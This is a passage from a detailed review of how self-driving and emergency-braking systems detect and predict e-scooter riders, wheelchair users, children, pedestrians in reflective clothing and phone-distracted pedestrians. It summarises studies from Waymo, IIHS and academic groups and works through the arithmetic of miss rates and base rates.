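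One of their checks supports the view that the label is the weak point. When they replaced the camera detector's output with the true boxes and labels, the average score for the rarest classes rose from 29.2 to 73.6. The lidar detector must already have located most of these objects, because the method can't add objects that the lidar detector missed.

The improvement from about 4 to 42 is large, but 42 is still less than half the score for adults. The result is also based on few riders, because the test used only part of the dataset's 395 boxes. More examples would probably help. CenterPoint averaged 30.2 on the rarest classes in Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, compared with 3.5 in nuScenes. Ma and colleagues think this is probably because Argoverse 2 has more examples of each class.

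### Telling riders from walkers in camera images

Apurv and colleagues, who had funding from Toyota, built one of the first systems for recognising e-scooter riders. They drove around in a car with six cameras and recorded 83 encounters with riders. Their program first used a detector trained on COCO to draw a box around every person in the image. It then made each box three times as wide and extended it downwards by a quarter of its height, to include any scooter. A second network classified the person in each enlarged crop as riding or not.

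The second network was trained on 18,948 crops, half of them showing riders, and correctly classified 91% of 2,497 test crops from a different day. This is the easier test, because someone had already found the person in each crop. The test crops came from only 12 encounters, so many showed the same rider moments apart.

The harder test used 276 whole images in which riders appeared 171 times. The full system correctly identified 127 of these appearances, a recall of 74%. The first stage, a detector, found 82% of the riders and failed to detect the other 31 as persons. The second stage, a classifier, got 91% of the detected riders right and mistook the other 13 for ordinary pedestrians.

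In most of the failures, the detector missed the person entirely rather than misclassifying them. The same detector found only 622 of the 985 other people in the images (63%), so these results don't show that riding a scooter made anyone harder to detect. Many of the missed riders were far away, but the walkers may have been even farther away, because the researchers chose these scenes for encounters with riders.

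Gilroy and colleagues then looked at partly hidden riders. Their test set had 1,130 images from public sources, 543 of e-scooter riders and 587 of pedestrians or cyclists. Between 0 and 99% of the person was blocked from view. They produced many of the images by pasting an object over the rider.

Occlusion is a particular problem for this task because parked cars, bins and other people tend to hide the lower part of the body, where the scooter is. If the detector in the two-stage method sees only someone's head and chest, it draws a short box, and extending that box by a quarter doesn't reach the scooter. Gilroy and colleagues therefore assumed that a person was partly hidden if the box's height was less than 2.5 times its width, and they extended those boxes further down.

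On these images, the 2021 method had an accuracy of 43.9% and the new one 59.9%. The paper reports this gain of 16 percentage points as a 15.93% improvement. These figures must count undetected people as errors, because otherwise answering "not a rider" for every image would score 52%. A better classifier raised the old system's accuracy only to 46%, so most of the gain came from the new person detector and the reshaped boxes, which the researchers changed together. Accuracy generally fell as more of the rider was hidden.

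These experiments used single images and networks that are now old. A car records a rider in many frames, often from changing angles, and may detect the scooter in one of them. Images with pasted objects are also a rough substitute for real street scenes.

Newer work has better data and better detectors. Rasch and Pai collected 8,706 images in Gothenburg over a full year, using a camera they carried on foot or mounted on a bicycle or e-scooter. They gave e-scooter riders their own class, with 5,091 examples, and drew one box around the rider and the scooter together. A detector can therefore learn to recognise the combination directly, without a second network.

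The best model, RF-DETR, had an average precision of 0.889 for e-scooter riders, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.813 for cyclists and 0.629 for pedestrians. This measure requires a tight overlap between predicted and labelled boxes, so the scores can't be compared with those from nuScenes. The pedestrian class included many small figures in the background, so the scores don't show that riders are easier to spot than walkers. They do show that a current detector can learn to recognise e-scooter riders well when it has thousands of examples. YOLO11, a lighter model better suited to real-time use, did almost as well on e-scooter riders, with 0.865.

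RF-DETR still does worse on distant riders. Its score was 0.950 for the riders who appeared largest, but 0.499 for those who took up less than the area of a 96-by-96-pixel square in an image 1,920 pixels wide. Rasch and Pai point out that distant people usually pose less immediate danger. That is reasonable for a bicycle or a slow car, but a car doing 45 mph has to respond from much further away.

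People can tell riders from walkers in these images fairly reliably. When three annotators independently labelled 258 of the images, their chance-corrected agreement on the class for e-scooter riders was 0.938 out of 1, and 0.877 for the smallest riders. Even a small image usually contains enough detail for a person to recognise a scooter, so the detectors have room to improve.

This carries over only partly to robotaxis, because Rasch and Pai took most of their images in daylight and good weather, all in one city, and often in places where cars don't drive. *Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites research in which around 40% of e-scooter injuries happened at night. The paper also says that most datasets with e-scooters concern detection or the rider's intention, and few show how a vehicle reacts. It rebuilds real encounters between cars and e-scooters in a simulator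 and varies the rider's movements, using a model in which people behave as if forces pushed them towards their goals and away from obstacles. It calls for a shared benchmark for such encounters, which the field still lacks.

Researchers have studied skateboarders much less. Rasch and Pai do not include a class for them, and the earlier work they review includes only one dataset with skateboards, from 2024, which labels the devices. Results for e-scooters may overstate how well cars can detect skateboarders, because a scooter's stem and handlebars rise to about waist height and often stay visible above a low obstacle, while a skateboard is a thin plank a few centimetres off the ground. Lidar may barely register the board, and software that removes ground points before detecting objects could remove it too. The car would then detect only a person standing sideways and gliding, so motion is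 probably a better clue to a skateboarder than appearance.

### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

The image experiments test only how the software labels a rider. Testing whether a car avoids the rider requires running the whole system, including the planner and the brakes. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo describe how the company did this in 2022 before it started driverless service in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix.

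The tests cover situations where another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. They don't cover broken sensors or other faults in the car, which Waymo tests separately.

Waymo began by systematically listing possible conflicts. It combined types of road user, starting and ending positions, manoeuvres, road features and traffic signals, then removed combinations that couldn't lead to a conflict or couldn't occur in the service area. It compared the list with human crash records and recordings of ordinary driving, and added complications such as blocked views, slopes and low sun. It also added new situations as its test cars encountered them.

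Waymo picked representative cases because testing every combination of speed and angle would have been unmanageable. It concentrated on cases of medium difficulty, since a scenario that every driver survives, or that no driver could, can't be used to compare drivers. To check its selection, Waymo varied the response time of its simulated human driver and tested whether slower versions crashed measurably more often. If they didn't, it collected more scenarios of that kind.

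All the scored tests ran in simulation, but mostly on real sensor data. Waymo staged scenes on a closed track with people, vehicles or mannequins, recorded them with the car's sensors, and replayed the recordings to each new version of the software. It could turn a safe encounter into a near miss by changing the other road user's position or speed. For scenes too dangerous or impractical to stage, it generated the sensor data artificially. This method is relevant to riders because the software had to find and classify them in noisy data, whereas a simpler simulation would have supplied a perfect list of objects.

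Waymo also repeated about 70 scenarios on the track with mannequins to check that the simulator did not make the car look safer than it was.

#### The attentive driver

Waymo compared its car with a simulated human driver that it calls NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". Unlike any real person, this driver is always sober, rested and already looking in the right direction when a conflict begins.

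The model's response time depends on how abruptly the danger develops. Suppose a scooter rider in a crosswalk turns out of it, towards the car. The surprising event starts when the rider begins to turn, and it ends when the evidence of danger is complete. Waymo calls the interval between the two the ramp-up time and uses a straight-line formula that it fitted to data on human drivers:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time.

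The ramp-up time is short for a sudden swerve, so the model responds quickly. It is longer for a slow drift because a human driver would take longer to realise that something was wrong.

Waymo used a smaller intercept for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, which makes the simulated driver quicker to react and harder to beat. Kusano and colleagues don't give either value. The choice could matter a good deal, since a car at 25 mph travels 3.4 metres in 0.3 seconds.

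Once the simulated driver responds, Waymo tests three manoeuvres (braking alone, swerving left and swerving right) and counts whichever turns out best. A real driver has to choose without knowing the outcome, so this also makes the model harder to beat. When the model replaced the responding driver in simulations of real fatal crashes, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%.

#### Passing the test

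Waymo sorted the scenarios into "safety groups" by the type of conflict and the other road user involved. To pass, the car had to have no more collisions and no more serious injury events than the simulated driver, both within each group and across two larger categories, all pedestrians and cyclists and all vehicles. For an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, a serious injury event was a crash with at least a 10% chance of serious injury, which Waymo estimated from the impact speed.

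The final set had more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups, and 48% of them involved a pedestrian or cyclist. Kusano and colleagues report that the car met the criteria for both collisions and serious injuries.

#### Riders in the new cities

Waymo's test cars met scooter and skateboard riders eight to nine times more often in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix than in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona, where its earlier driverless service ran. Encounters in which a rider came within 3 metres at more than 5 metres per second were 17 times more frequent, so a given encounter in the dense cities was about twice as likely to be that close and fast. At that distance and speed, a rider who turns towards the car reaches it in 0.6 seconds or less.

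The Chandler scenarios already included riders who used the road like vehicles and riders who used crosswalks like pedestrians. Waymo found that the scenarios did not adequately cover riders who switch between these behaviors by suddenly leaving a crosswalk partway across, or riders who travel the wrong way along the road. In one of the new scenarios, a scooter rider leaves a crosswalk and enters the car's path while a pickup truck parked near the corner blocks the car's view.

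One would expect this gap when a system predicts movement from a road user's type. A pedestrian in a crosswalk will probably cross to the far kerb, and a vehicle in a lane will probably follow it. Someone on a scooter can do either and switch halfway. Even a correct label of "scooter rider" wouldn't show which path the rider will take next, so the planner still has to leave room for both.

#### How much the pass shows about riders

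Kusano and colleagues publish no separate score for scooter and skateboard riders. They don't say how many of the 13,000 scenarios included these riders, or whether riders had their own safety group. This weakens the result for riders, because a good score with pedestrians could mask a bad one with riders in the same group.

Testing riders and walkers as one group can hide a car's poor performance around riders. Suppose a group has 400 scenarios, 360 with walkers and 40 with riders. The simulated driver hits 36 walkers and 4 riders, a total of 40 people. The car hits 20 walkers and 12 riders, a total of 32. The car passes comfortably because it hits fewer people overall, although it hits three times as many riders as the simulated driver. Waymo introduced safety groups to stop good results in one area from hiding bad ones in another, but this works only for road users who have their own group.

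There is no evidence that anything like this happened. In at least one case, Waymo's engineers looked beyond the totals and noticed that a new software version had more collisions than the previous one in a group of pedestrian crossings, though it still passed. The old version had braked lightly and slipped past the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder and sometimes touched them. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and kept it. Waymo may have been right, but it was making a judgement call about its own product, and the case shows that a collision count doesn't fully measure how safely a car drives.

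Waymo also chose the scenarios, built the simulated driver, set its response time and ran the tests. But the design is careful, and several choices made the test harder to pass, so it is reasonable to treat the result as evidence that the 2022 system handled pedestrians and cyclists as a group about as well as an attentive human. The evidence is weak for skateboard and scooter riders alone, but it would be much stronger if Waymo reported collision counts for those riders for both its system and the simulated driver, which it must have the data to do.

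The tests also don't vary appearance much. Kusano and colleagues explain that testing every look of every object would multiply the number of scenarios by hundreds or thousands. They rely instead on a separate evaluation to show that the perception software recognises different kinds of road user, but they don't report its results. So these tests could miss problems the car has with a rider whose board is hidden or whose device is unusual.

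Waymo checked whether its list of scenarios was complete by reviewing 419 events from road testing. In each event, a test driver had taken over, a simulation then ended in a collision, and another road user had started the conflict. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of the events (25%), and Waymo added new ones. Of the 106, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in new ways. Kusano and colleagues don't break down the other 60, so some may have involved riders.

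## Wheelchair users, children and people in reflective clothing

Waymo's collision tests show little about how a car handles someone whose body, equipment or clothing its software has rarely encountered. The best-known case involves a wheelchair user and is based on one person's account. Researchers have taken measurements for children and people in reflective clothing, but not with robotaxis.

### The wheelchair user who travels backwards

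In her talk *We Count*, Jutta Treviranus, who founded the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, recalls testing machine-learning models in 2015 that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She gave them a scenario with a friend who pushes herself backwards in her wheelchair and follows an erratic path. Every model directed the vehicle to drive on, which would have run the friend over.

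The developers told Treviranus to come back after they had trained the models on more data about people in wheelchairs. When she did, the retrained models chose to run her friend over "with greater confidence". Treviranus attributes this to the new data, from which the models had learned that people in wheelchairs move forward.

She gives no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a model has data on n wheelchair users, all of whom moved in the direction their chair faced. A standard estimate of the chance that the next one will do the same is

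(n + 1)/(n + 2).

With 10 examples that is 92%, and with 1,000 it is 99.9%. If the car drives on whenever the estimated risk is below 10%, it does so in both cases, but with much more confidence in the second.

The extra confidence also makes the prediction harder to overturn when the tracker measures the chair moving the other way. Suppose each tracker update is three times as likely if the person is moving backwards as if she is moving forwards. After 10 examples, the odds start at 11 to 1 in favour of forward motion, and three updates outweigh them (3³ = 27). After 1,000 examples, the odds start at 1,001 to 1, and it takes seven updates (3⁶ is only 729). At ten updates a second, the four extra updates take 0.4 seconds, during which a car doing 25 mph travels 4.5 metres. Real models don't count examples this neatly, and consecutive updates are not independent evidence, but greater confidence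 still delays the correction.

In Treviranus's version, the software may well have detected her friend and labelled her correctly, but it predicted the friend's path wrongly. A simpler program that extended the friend's measured motion in a straight line would have done better, at least until she swerved, because it would have ignored which way the chair was facing.

More data would also have helped if it had included enough people who travel backwards. Treviranus (2017) explains in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* that developers often "clean" their data by removing outliers as noise, so that the dominant patterns stand out. They may therefore discard the recordings they do have of such people.

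That article also contains an earlier version of the story. The friend is Adam, who has cerebral palsy and pushes his wheelchair backwards with his feet, faster than most people walk, while craning his neck to see behind him. At intersections, well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his chair and push him back onto the sidewalk. Treviranus predicts that machines are unlikely to understand him any better. She doesn't mention having tested any, although by her later account the first test took place two years before the article.

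*Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, doesn't mention the test either. It describes an October 2018 workshop where a participant spoke of a friend who propels their wheelchair backwards. These omissions don't show that the test never happened. The 2017 article was only two pages long, and developers who let Treviranus try unfinished models may have asked her not to write about it.

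The Austin Monitor reported a more dramatic account from a talk at the South by Southwest conference. Megan Lawrence, who worked on accessibility at Microsoft, said that autonomous vehicles in Toronto had run into people in wheelchairs because the cars weren't programmed to recognise them as pedestrians. This is probably Treviranus's story, since Treviranus works in Toronto and the two women had at least one project in common, a report on disability and AI in which the AI Now Institute (2019) thanked them both. If so, a test in which nobody was hurt was retold as real collisions.

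The supposed cause also changed. DREDF's *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, a report by a disability rights group, fairly calls the account "anecdotal evidence", but adds that the system had failed to recognise the woman as a person. Treviranus's talk doesn't include that detail. The cause matters because more pictures of ordinary wheelchair users should help if the software doesn't recognise a wheelchair user as a person, but could make things worse if it expects the woman to move forward.

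Treviranus's account is first-hand, and the mechanism she describes is plausible. But she doesn't name the developer or model. She also doesn't say how many times she ran the test, what the new training data contained or how the models expressed their confidence, so nobody can repeat the test. Her story illustrates a real risk well, but it is weak evidence about the models she tested, which are now a decade old, and almost no evidence about today's robotaxis.

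In her 2017 article, she announced a "race to the edge", in which developers would run their systems on secret tests of unusual cases and the organisers would publish the results. This could have produced better evidence. For this case, a useful test would have the same person cross the same road many times, forwards and backwards, and compare the paths the software predicted. Trewin and colleagues point out that developers need data on disabled people to build fair systems, but that gathering it can threaten those people's privacy.

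### How often detectors miss children

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) counted how often detectors missed children. They ran eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images taken from cars. Four of the detectors were designed to find many kinds of objects, and the other four only pedestrians.

Two annotators judged from the images whether each person was an adult or a child, and a third person settled disagreements. This gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. The annotators skipped anyone less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. The researchers did not label disability, because they thought it was too hard to identify consistently from a car's camera. A detector counted as finding a person if its box overlapped the true one by more than half, and the miss rate is the share of people it didn't find.

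On average, the detectors missed 46.6% of the children and 26.9% of the adults, a gap of 19.67 percentage points. *Bias Behind the Wheel*, a later revision of the paper under a new title, reports a similar gap of 20.14 points.

The more accurate detectors had the same problem. In the revised figures, Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults but 26% of children, five times the rate. PRNet, the weakest of the eight, missed 44% of adults and 61% of children. Children made up only 3% of the sample, so the overall scores barely reflect the gap.

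Li and colleagues attribute the gap to size. Children take up less of an image, and the people whom the detectors missed also tended to have small boxes. The geometry is simple. A person's height in the image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance. If a detector first picks up an adult of 1.75 metres at 60 metres, then a child of 1.1 metres reaches the same height in the image at

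60 × 1.1/1.75 ≈ 38 metres.

At 25 mph this makes little difference, because the car needs only 20 metres to stop. At 45 mph it needs 49 metres, assuming the same reaction time and braking. It can stop for the adult, but it reaches the child at more than half its original speed.

Size may not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not compare children with adults who looked equally small, so they could not tell whether a gap would remain. Detectors may also have seen too few children in training. In a check on "data imbalance" included in the revised paper, the researchers removed up to 80% of the adults from the test images and found that the gap persisted. But a detector's miss rate for children doesn't depend on how many adults are in the test images, so the check can't show whether training on more children would narrow the gap.

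#### Skin tone and darkness

The finding in the paper's original title does not hold in the revised version. In the 2023 version, detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, based on 3,513 labelled pedestrians. Almost all of that gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet, which missed dark-skinned people 31 and 28 points more often. The average gap for the other six was about a quarter of a point.

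Both detectors had missed exactly 38.78% of the dark-skinned pedestrians. That is an odd coincidence for two different networks and may point to a processing error. In the revised tables, YOLOX misses between 2% and 5% of them, depending on image contrast. There was no significant gap overall in the revised results. Some detectors' miss rates still differed by skin tone under particular conditions, but several of these detectors missed light-skinned people more often. The revised study therefore doesn't support the claim that pedestrian detectors generally put dark-skinned people at greater risk, though other detectors, or a particular company's cars, could still be biased.

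Darkness had a larger effect. In the 2023 version, the average miss rate rose from 22% by day to 42% at night for adults, and from 44% to 68% for children. The detectors missed women and men at about the same rate by day, but at night they missed women 3.5 percentage points more often.

The gap in miss rates between children and adults also seemed to widen at night, from 22 to 27 percentage points. This is uncertain because the percentages imply that the night images contained only about 70 children, and because the widening came from the four general detectors, whose figures changed in the revision. For the four pedestrian-only detectors, whose overall miss rates for children did not change in the revision, the gap averaged 20 points by day and 18 at night.

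The study gives good evidence that children are harder to detect in single camera images, but it tested research detectors, so it can't show how often a robotaxi misses a child.

#### Cruise's internal reports

In 2023, The Intercept obtained internal reports from the robotaxi company Cruise, General Motors' self-driving division. According to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*, the reports showed that Cruise knew its cars had problems detecting children, and knew how often human drivers had to take over, but kept the cars on the street.

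In the most specific incident, a car on a test drive reportedly hit a child-sized dummy at 28 mph even though its software had recognised it. The car must have detected the dummy too late or made a mistake after detecting it, rather than missing it entirely. A car travelling at 28 mph needs about 24 metres to stop. If the software recognised the dummy at 40 metres, the error was probably in path prediction or the planner. If it did so at 10 metres, the car could not have stopped in time, because either detection was too slow or the car was going too fast.

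The press account doesn't give that distance. One collision with a dummy also can't show how often Cruise's cars would have hit a child. The reports are stronger evidence of what the company knew, since its own staff had raised the problem.

### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

Safety campaigns have long told pedestrians to wear something reflective at night. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body that rates cars for safety, tested how this advice works with automatic emergency braking (AEB), a driver-assistance feature. None of the cars tested was self-driving.

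Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, used three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy that was crossing its path in the dark. The dummy wore one of four outfits:

- a black sweatshirt and trousers
- the same black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints
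- a reflective jacket over black trousers
- a white sweatshirt and trousers

The researchers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux (the US government recommends 20). The cars used their low beams, except in one extra set of runs with high beams, black clothing and no street lighting.

The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru hit it once, in a run with reflective strips and 10 lux of light, after slowing by more than 80%. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed for each combination. These are the low-beam results for the two cars that struggled:

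| Car | Street lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

A figure of 0% means the car hit the dummy at the full 25 mph. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for a dummy wearing reflective strips at any level of lighting. The Mazda did worse when the dummy wore the strips than when it wore plain black clothes.

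The rest of the table is harder to interpret. With more street light, the Mazda did much better when the dummy wore black but slightly worse when it wore white. The Honda braked almost to a stop for white clothing at 10 lux and did worse at 20. Some of this may be chance. The Subaru's single collision made up 2% of its runs, which implies about 50 runs per car, or roughly four for each combination. The result for reflective strips is much firmer, because the two cars that never braked for them each had about a dozen runs.

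IIHS doesn't know why the strips caused this. They are placed on the limbs and joints because human drivers quickly recognise a walking body from a few moving points of light. David Kidd, the study's lead author, said that the moving strips probably "confounded their sensors". One possible explanation is that the strips reflect the headlights straight back at the car, so a camera records a few very bright lines against black, and a detector trained on the outlines of whole bodies doesn't recognise a person. This is a guess, because the test recorded the cars' braking and not their internal processing. Braking data alone doesn't show whether a system failed to detect the person or detected and mislabelled them.

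Kidd and Spivey suggest that the hardware may be inadequate or the detection algorithms "too brittle" for the range of clothes people wear at night. The Subaru's near-perfect record shows that an ordinary 2023 car can handle all four outfits at this speed, so the problem is not inherent in emergency braking.

The Honda had earned "advanced", the second-highest grade mentioned, in IIHS's night-time evaluation, where the dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. A manufacturer can do well on a test that uses only one outfit without building a system that reliably detects pedestrians in other clothes.

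Pedestrians still have reason to wear reflective clothing, because human drivers do most of the driving and do see it. Streetsblog's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025) quotes Kidd as saying that the official advice to wear it should stand. IIHS's earlier research found that pedestrian AEB cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, so pedestrians there have little reason to count on it, whatever they are wearing. Road workers and emergency crews have the most at stake, because they often have to wear reflective strips. But the test used strips on black clothing rather than the orange or yellow of most work gear, and IIHS says researchers still need to test the real equipment.

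### Where lidar can help

Lidar should help most with misleading contrast, because it supplies its own light and street lighting hardly matters. In Tempe, Uber's lidar detected Elaine Herzberg at night, in a dark coat, from about 100 metres away. Dark cloth still shortens the range by returning a weaker pulse. Reflective strips can return so much light that some lidars register false points around them, but the rest of the body also returns points, so the software receives more than a few bright lines.

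Lidar helps only partly with small bodies. A child is again harder to detect than an adult, because fewer rows of lidar pulses hit a shorter body. If the rows are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 14 centimetres apart at 40 metres, so about 12 hit an adult of 1.75 metres and 8 hit a child of 1.1 metres. At 80 metres the numbers fall to 6 and 4. Lidar does measure the true distance, which lets the software tell a child nearby from an adult further away even if both are the same height in the camera image.

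Lidar does little to make up for a shortage of training examples. A network trained on few wheelchair users will be unreliable at recognizing them, whether from lidar points or camera pixels, and driving datasets contain few labels for unusual road users of any kind. Lidar points do show that something solid is there, however, and a car can brake for it without identifying it if its software allows this.

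Unexpected motion is mostly a problem for the software that interprets the sensor data. Lidar could measure the position of Treviranus's friend to within a few centimetres, many times a second, which would show that she was rolling backwards. The software would still have to give that measurement more weight than its prediction that a wheelchair will move forwards.

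## Pedestrians looking at a phone: can a car recognise inattention?

A car can usually detect and track a pedestrian who is reading a phone as well as it can any other pedestrian, but it can't assume that she will notice the car and stop.

Estimates of how common distracted pedestrians are vary with the definition. *When Vehicles See Pedestrians with Phones* (Rangesh and Trivedi, 2018) cites a study in which 29.8% of pedestrians did something distracting while crossing, not necessarily using a phone. *Safe and Efficient Navigation Considering Texting Pedestrians via Attention-Aware Cost-map Tuning* (Tadano, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 12% to 45% for public spaces. In a Hefei survey cited in *The Adaptability and Challenges of Autonomous Vehicles to Pedestrians in Urban China* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020), 40% of 405 people had used a phone while crossing a road that week.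 That counts anyone who did it even once, so the share of crossings that involve a phone is probably much lower.

### What a camera can pick up

People reading a phone tend to tilt their head down and raise a forearm, and people making a call hold a hand beside the ear. Phone users also walk more slowly and with a different stride. *Impact of Smartphone Distraction on Pedestrians' Crossing Behaviour* (2018) describes a preliminary study by Zaki and Sayed that used gait to identify distracted pedestrians in video of crosswalks.

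The phone is a poor cue. It measures roughly 15 by 7 centimetres, the hand covers much of it, and from behind the body hides it completely. In an image from a camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 60-degree view, an adult 1.75 metres tall standing about 15 metres away is 200 pixels tall, and the phone is at most 17 pixels by 8. A car doing 25 mph needs 20 metres to stop, so it must detect the phone from further away than that. At 40 metres the phone shrinks to 6 pixels by 3. A sharper camera extends these distances, but body posture will still be visible from further away than the phone.

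### From single images to five frames

Rangesh and Trivedi parked a car with four cameras at an intersection on the campus of the University of California, San Diego, and collected 1,586 cropped images of pedestrians. They trained a program on three quarters of the images and tested it on the rest. The program classifies each pedestrian as texting, talking on the phone or doing neither.

The system starts by locating eight joints of the upper body. To find each hand, it extends the line from elbow to wrist by a fifth, then cuts out a small square around that point. It compares the square with hands from training images of people in similar poses and copies the label of the best match, such as "cellphone". A separate network estimates the direction of gaze from the head. A final classifier combines the pose, hand and gaze information.

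The researchers also trained versions with fewer cues. These are the shares of people each version labelled correctly:

| Cues | Neither | Texting | Phone call | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | 94% | 58% | 20% | 81.0% |
| Pose | 90% | 65% | 67% | 85.8% |
| Pose and hands | 93% | 71% | 81% | 91.6% |
| Pose, hands and gaze | 97% | 88% | 89% | 94.6% |

Hands alone were enough to correctly identify only one in five callers. Gaze helped most with texting, because it distinguishes people reading a phone from people just carrying one. Most of the remaining errors involved people about 200 pixels tall or shorter. The researchers excluded night scenes, where even humans struggle to identify small objects.

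Later systems added a second camera or used several consecutive frames. The newest, by Li, Liu and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, combines pose and appearance over five frames (*Detecting Phone-Induced Pedestrian Distraction via a Multimodal Fusion Transformer*, 2026). They labelled 287 pedestrians in 20,741 images. Of the pedestrians, 106 were looking at a phone, 59 were making a call and 122 were doing neither.

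For every frame, one network summarises the cropped image of the person as 128 numbers. A second network locates 18 joints, and a third turns their coordinates into another 128 numbers. The system then mixes the two summaries using "attention", a calculation that decides how much each should draw on the other. The weight that summary i gives to summary j is

weight = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₛ exp(qᵢ·kₛ/√d),

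where q and k are lists of d numbers computed from the summaries, and the sum runs over both of them. If the scores inside the exponentials are 2 for pose and 1 for appearance, pose gets a weight of 73% and appearance 27%. The network learns to compute q and k during training, so the balance can shift from frame to frame, for instance when the phone is out of sight. A last network applies the same kind of calculation across the five frames and outputs a probability for each of the three classes.

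The system labelled 95% of the test sequences correctly, compared with 89% for the next best methods. Its accuracy fell to 89% without the appearance network and to 85% without the pose network. Removing the pose network affected the detection of phone calls most, reducing the share the system found from 97% to 58%.

Calls were also the least reliable label. Their precision was 0.84, so about one in six detected calls was wrong, compared with a precision of 0.95 for people looking at a phone. The training data included fewer callers, and people also raise a hand for other reasons.

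Five frames last a sixth of a second at a typical 30 frames per second. That is less than half a step, so the system can hardly be using gait. The images also came from a dataset built for recognising the same person in different pictures, not for finding phone users ahead of a moving car.

### When most people are not on a phone

Precision depends on how common phone users are. In the Berlin data, 62% of the images show someone on a phone, far more than on most streets.

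For a car, the two kinds of phone use can count as one alarm. The system recognised 93% of the sequences in which people were not using a phone, so it gave the other 7% a phone label. That is its false-alarm rate. To find how many phone users it missed, take 1,000 sequences with the same mix as the images, 616 with a phone and 384 without. It labels 357 of the 384 correctly as "no engagement". The precision of that label is 0.98, so about 7 phone users received it too, and the system caught the other 609, or 99%. Its precision for phone use of any kind is therefore

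609/(609 + 27) ≈ 96%.

Now suppose that one pedestrian in ten is on a phone. Out of 1,000 people, the system catches 99 of the 100 phone users and raises a false alarm for 7% of the other 900, which is 63 people. Precision falls to

99/(99 + 63) ≈ 61%.

About two in five alarms are now wrong, although the system is as good as before at telling phone users from other pedestrians. If three in ten pedestrians are on a phone, 86% of alarms are correct.

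The estimate for calls alone depends more on the class shares. Calls make up 22% of the images. At that share, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.84, the system would find 218 of 225 calls in 1,000 sequences and raise 42 false alarms among the other 775, a rate of 5.4%. On a street where 36 people in 1,000 are making calls, it would find 35 of them and raise 52 false alarms, for a precision of 40%. But the published scores can't all be right for this mix of classes, because the predicted labels would add up to 102% of the sequences. Calls were probably rarer in the test set. If they made up 11% of it, the false-alarm rate would be 2.3% and the precision on the street 61%.

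All these figures assume that the system makes errors at the same rate on a street as in the test, which is doubtful. The test had 1,425 sequences but only 43 pedestrians. If the mix was typical, about 18 of them were not using a phone, and mislabelling one of those 18 throughout would produce a false-alarm rate of nearly 6%. If the true false-alarm rate were 2%, precision on the one-in-ten street would be 85%, and if it were 20%, precision would be 35%.

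Whether false alarms matter depends on the car's response. Slowing slightly for 63 people who were paying attention would delay the car a little, but braking hard for them could get it hit from behind. Li and colleagues did not connect their detector to a car or simulator, so they could not measure its effect on crashes, near misses or delays.

### Has the pedestrian looked at the car?

A person can watch the traffic while holding a phone, or be distracted without one, so some researchers try to detect whether a pedestrian has looked at the car.

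*Do Pedestrians Pay Attention?* (Belkada, Bertoni and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that detects attention from body joints, because a camera often can't resolve the pupils at driving distances. An existing program finds 17 joints, including the eyes, ears and nose, and a small network uses their positions to judge whether the person is looking at the camera. The researchers also built a dataset called LOOK, with labels for almost 8,000 people in images from four cities. Four annotators judged each person, and a label counted only if three of them agreed. This makes the labels more trustworthy but removes ambiguous cases from the test.

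On JAAD, an older set of short clips filmed from cars, the method reached an average precision of 85.9 out of 100. It scored 87.9 for people more than 240 pixels tall and 78.7 for those under 110. Using only the head joints worked about as well as using those of the whole body, so the network mainly measures which way the head is pointing. Adding a cropped picture of the head made the results worse, which the researchers attribute to the network memorising faces and backgrounds.

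*Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) returns to using pictures of the face. It adds a looking-or-not output to a face detector and trains it on faces outlined by hand. Belkada and colleagues had cropped the top third of each person's bounding box instead, which may partly explain why their pictures helped so little.

The base-rate problem also affects detecting whether pedestrians are looking. Belkada and colleagues tested on equal numbers of people looking and not looking, but in their datasets pedestrians were looking in only 9% to 18% of the labelled instances. Suppose a detector finds 85% of the people who are looking and wrongly flags 15% of the rest. Its precision is 85% on the balanced test, but falls to 36% if only 9% of people are looking, so nearly two thirds of the people it marks as looking are not. These errors are worse than false phone detections, which make a car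 needlessly careful, because they could lead the car to rely on someone who doesn't know it is coming.

Even a correct label shows only which way a pedestrian's head is pointing. In Tempe, Elaine Herzberg was looking towards the Uber car about a second before it hit her.

### Do these cues improve prediction?

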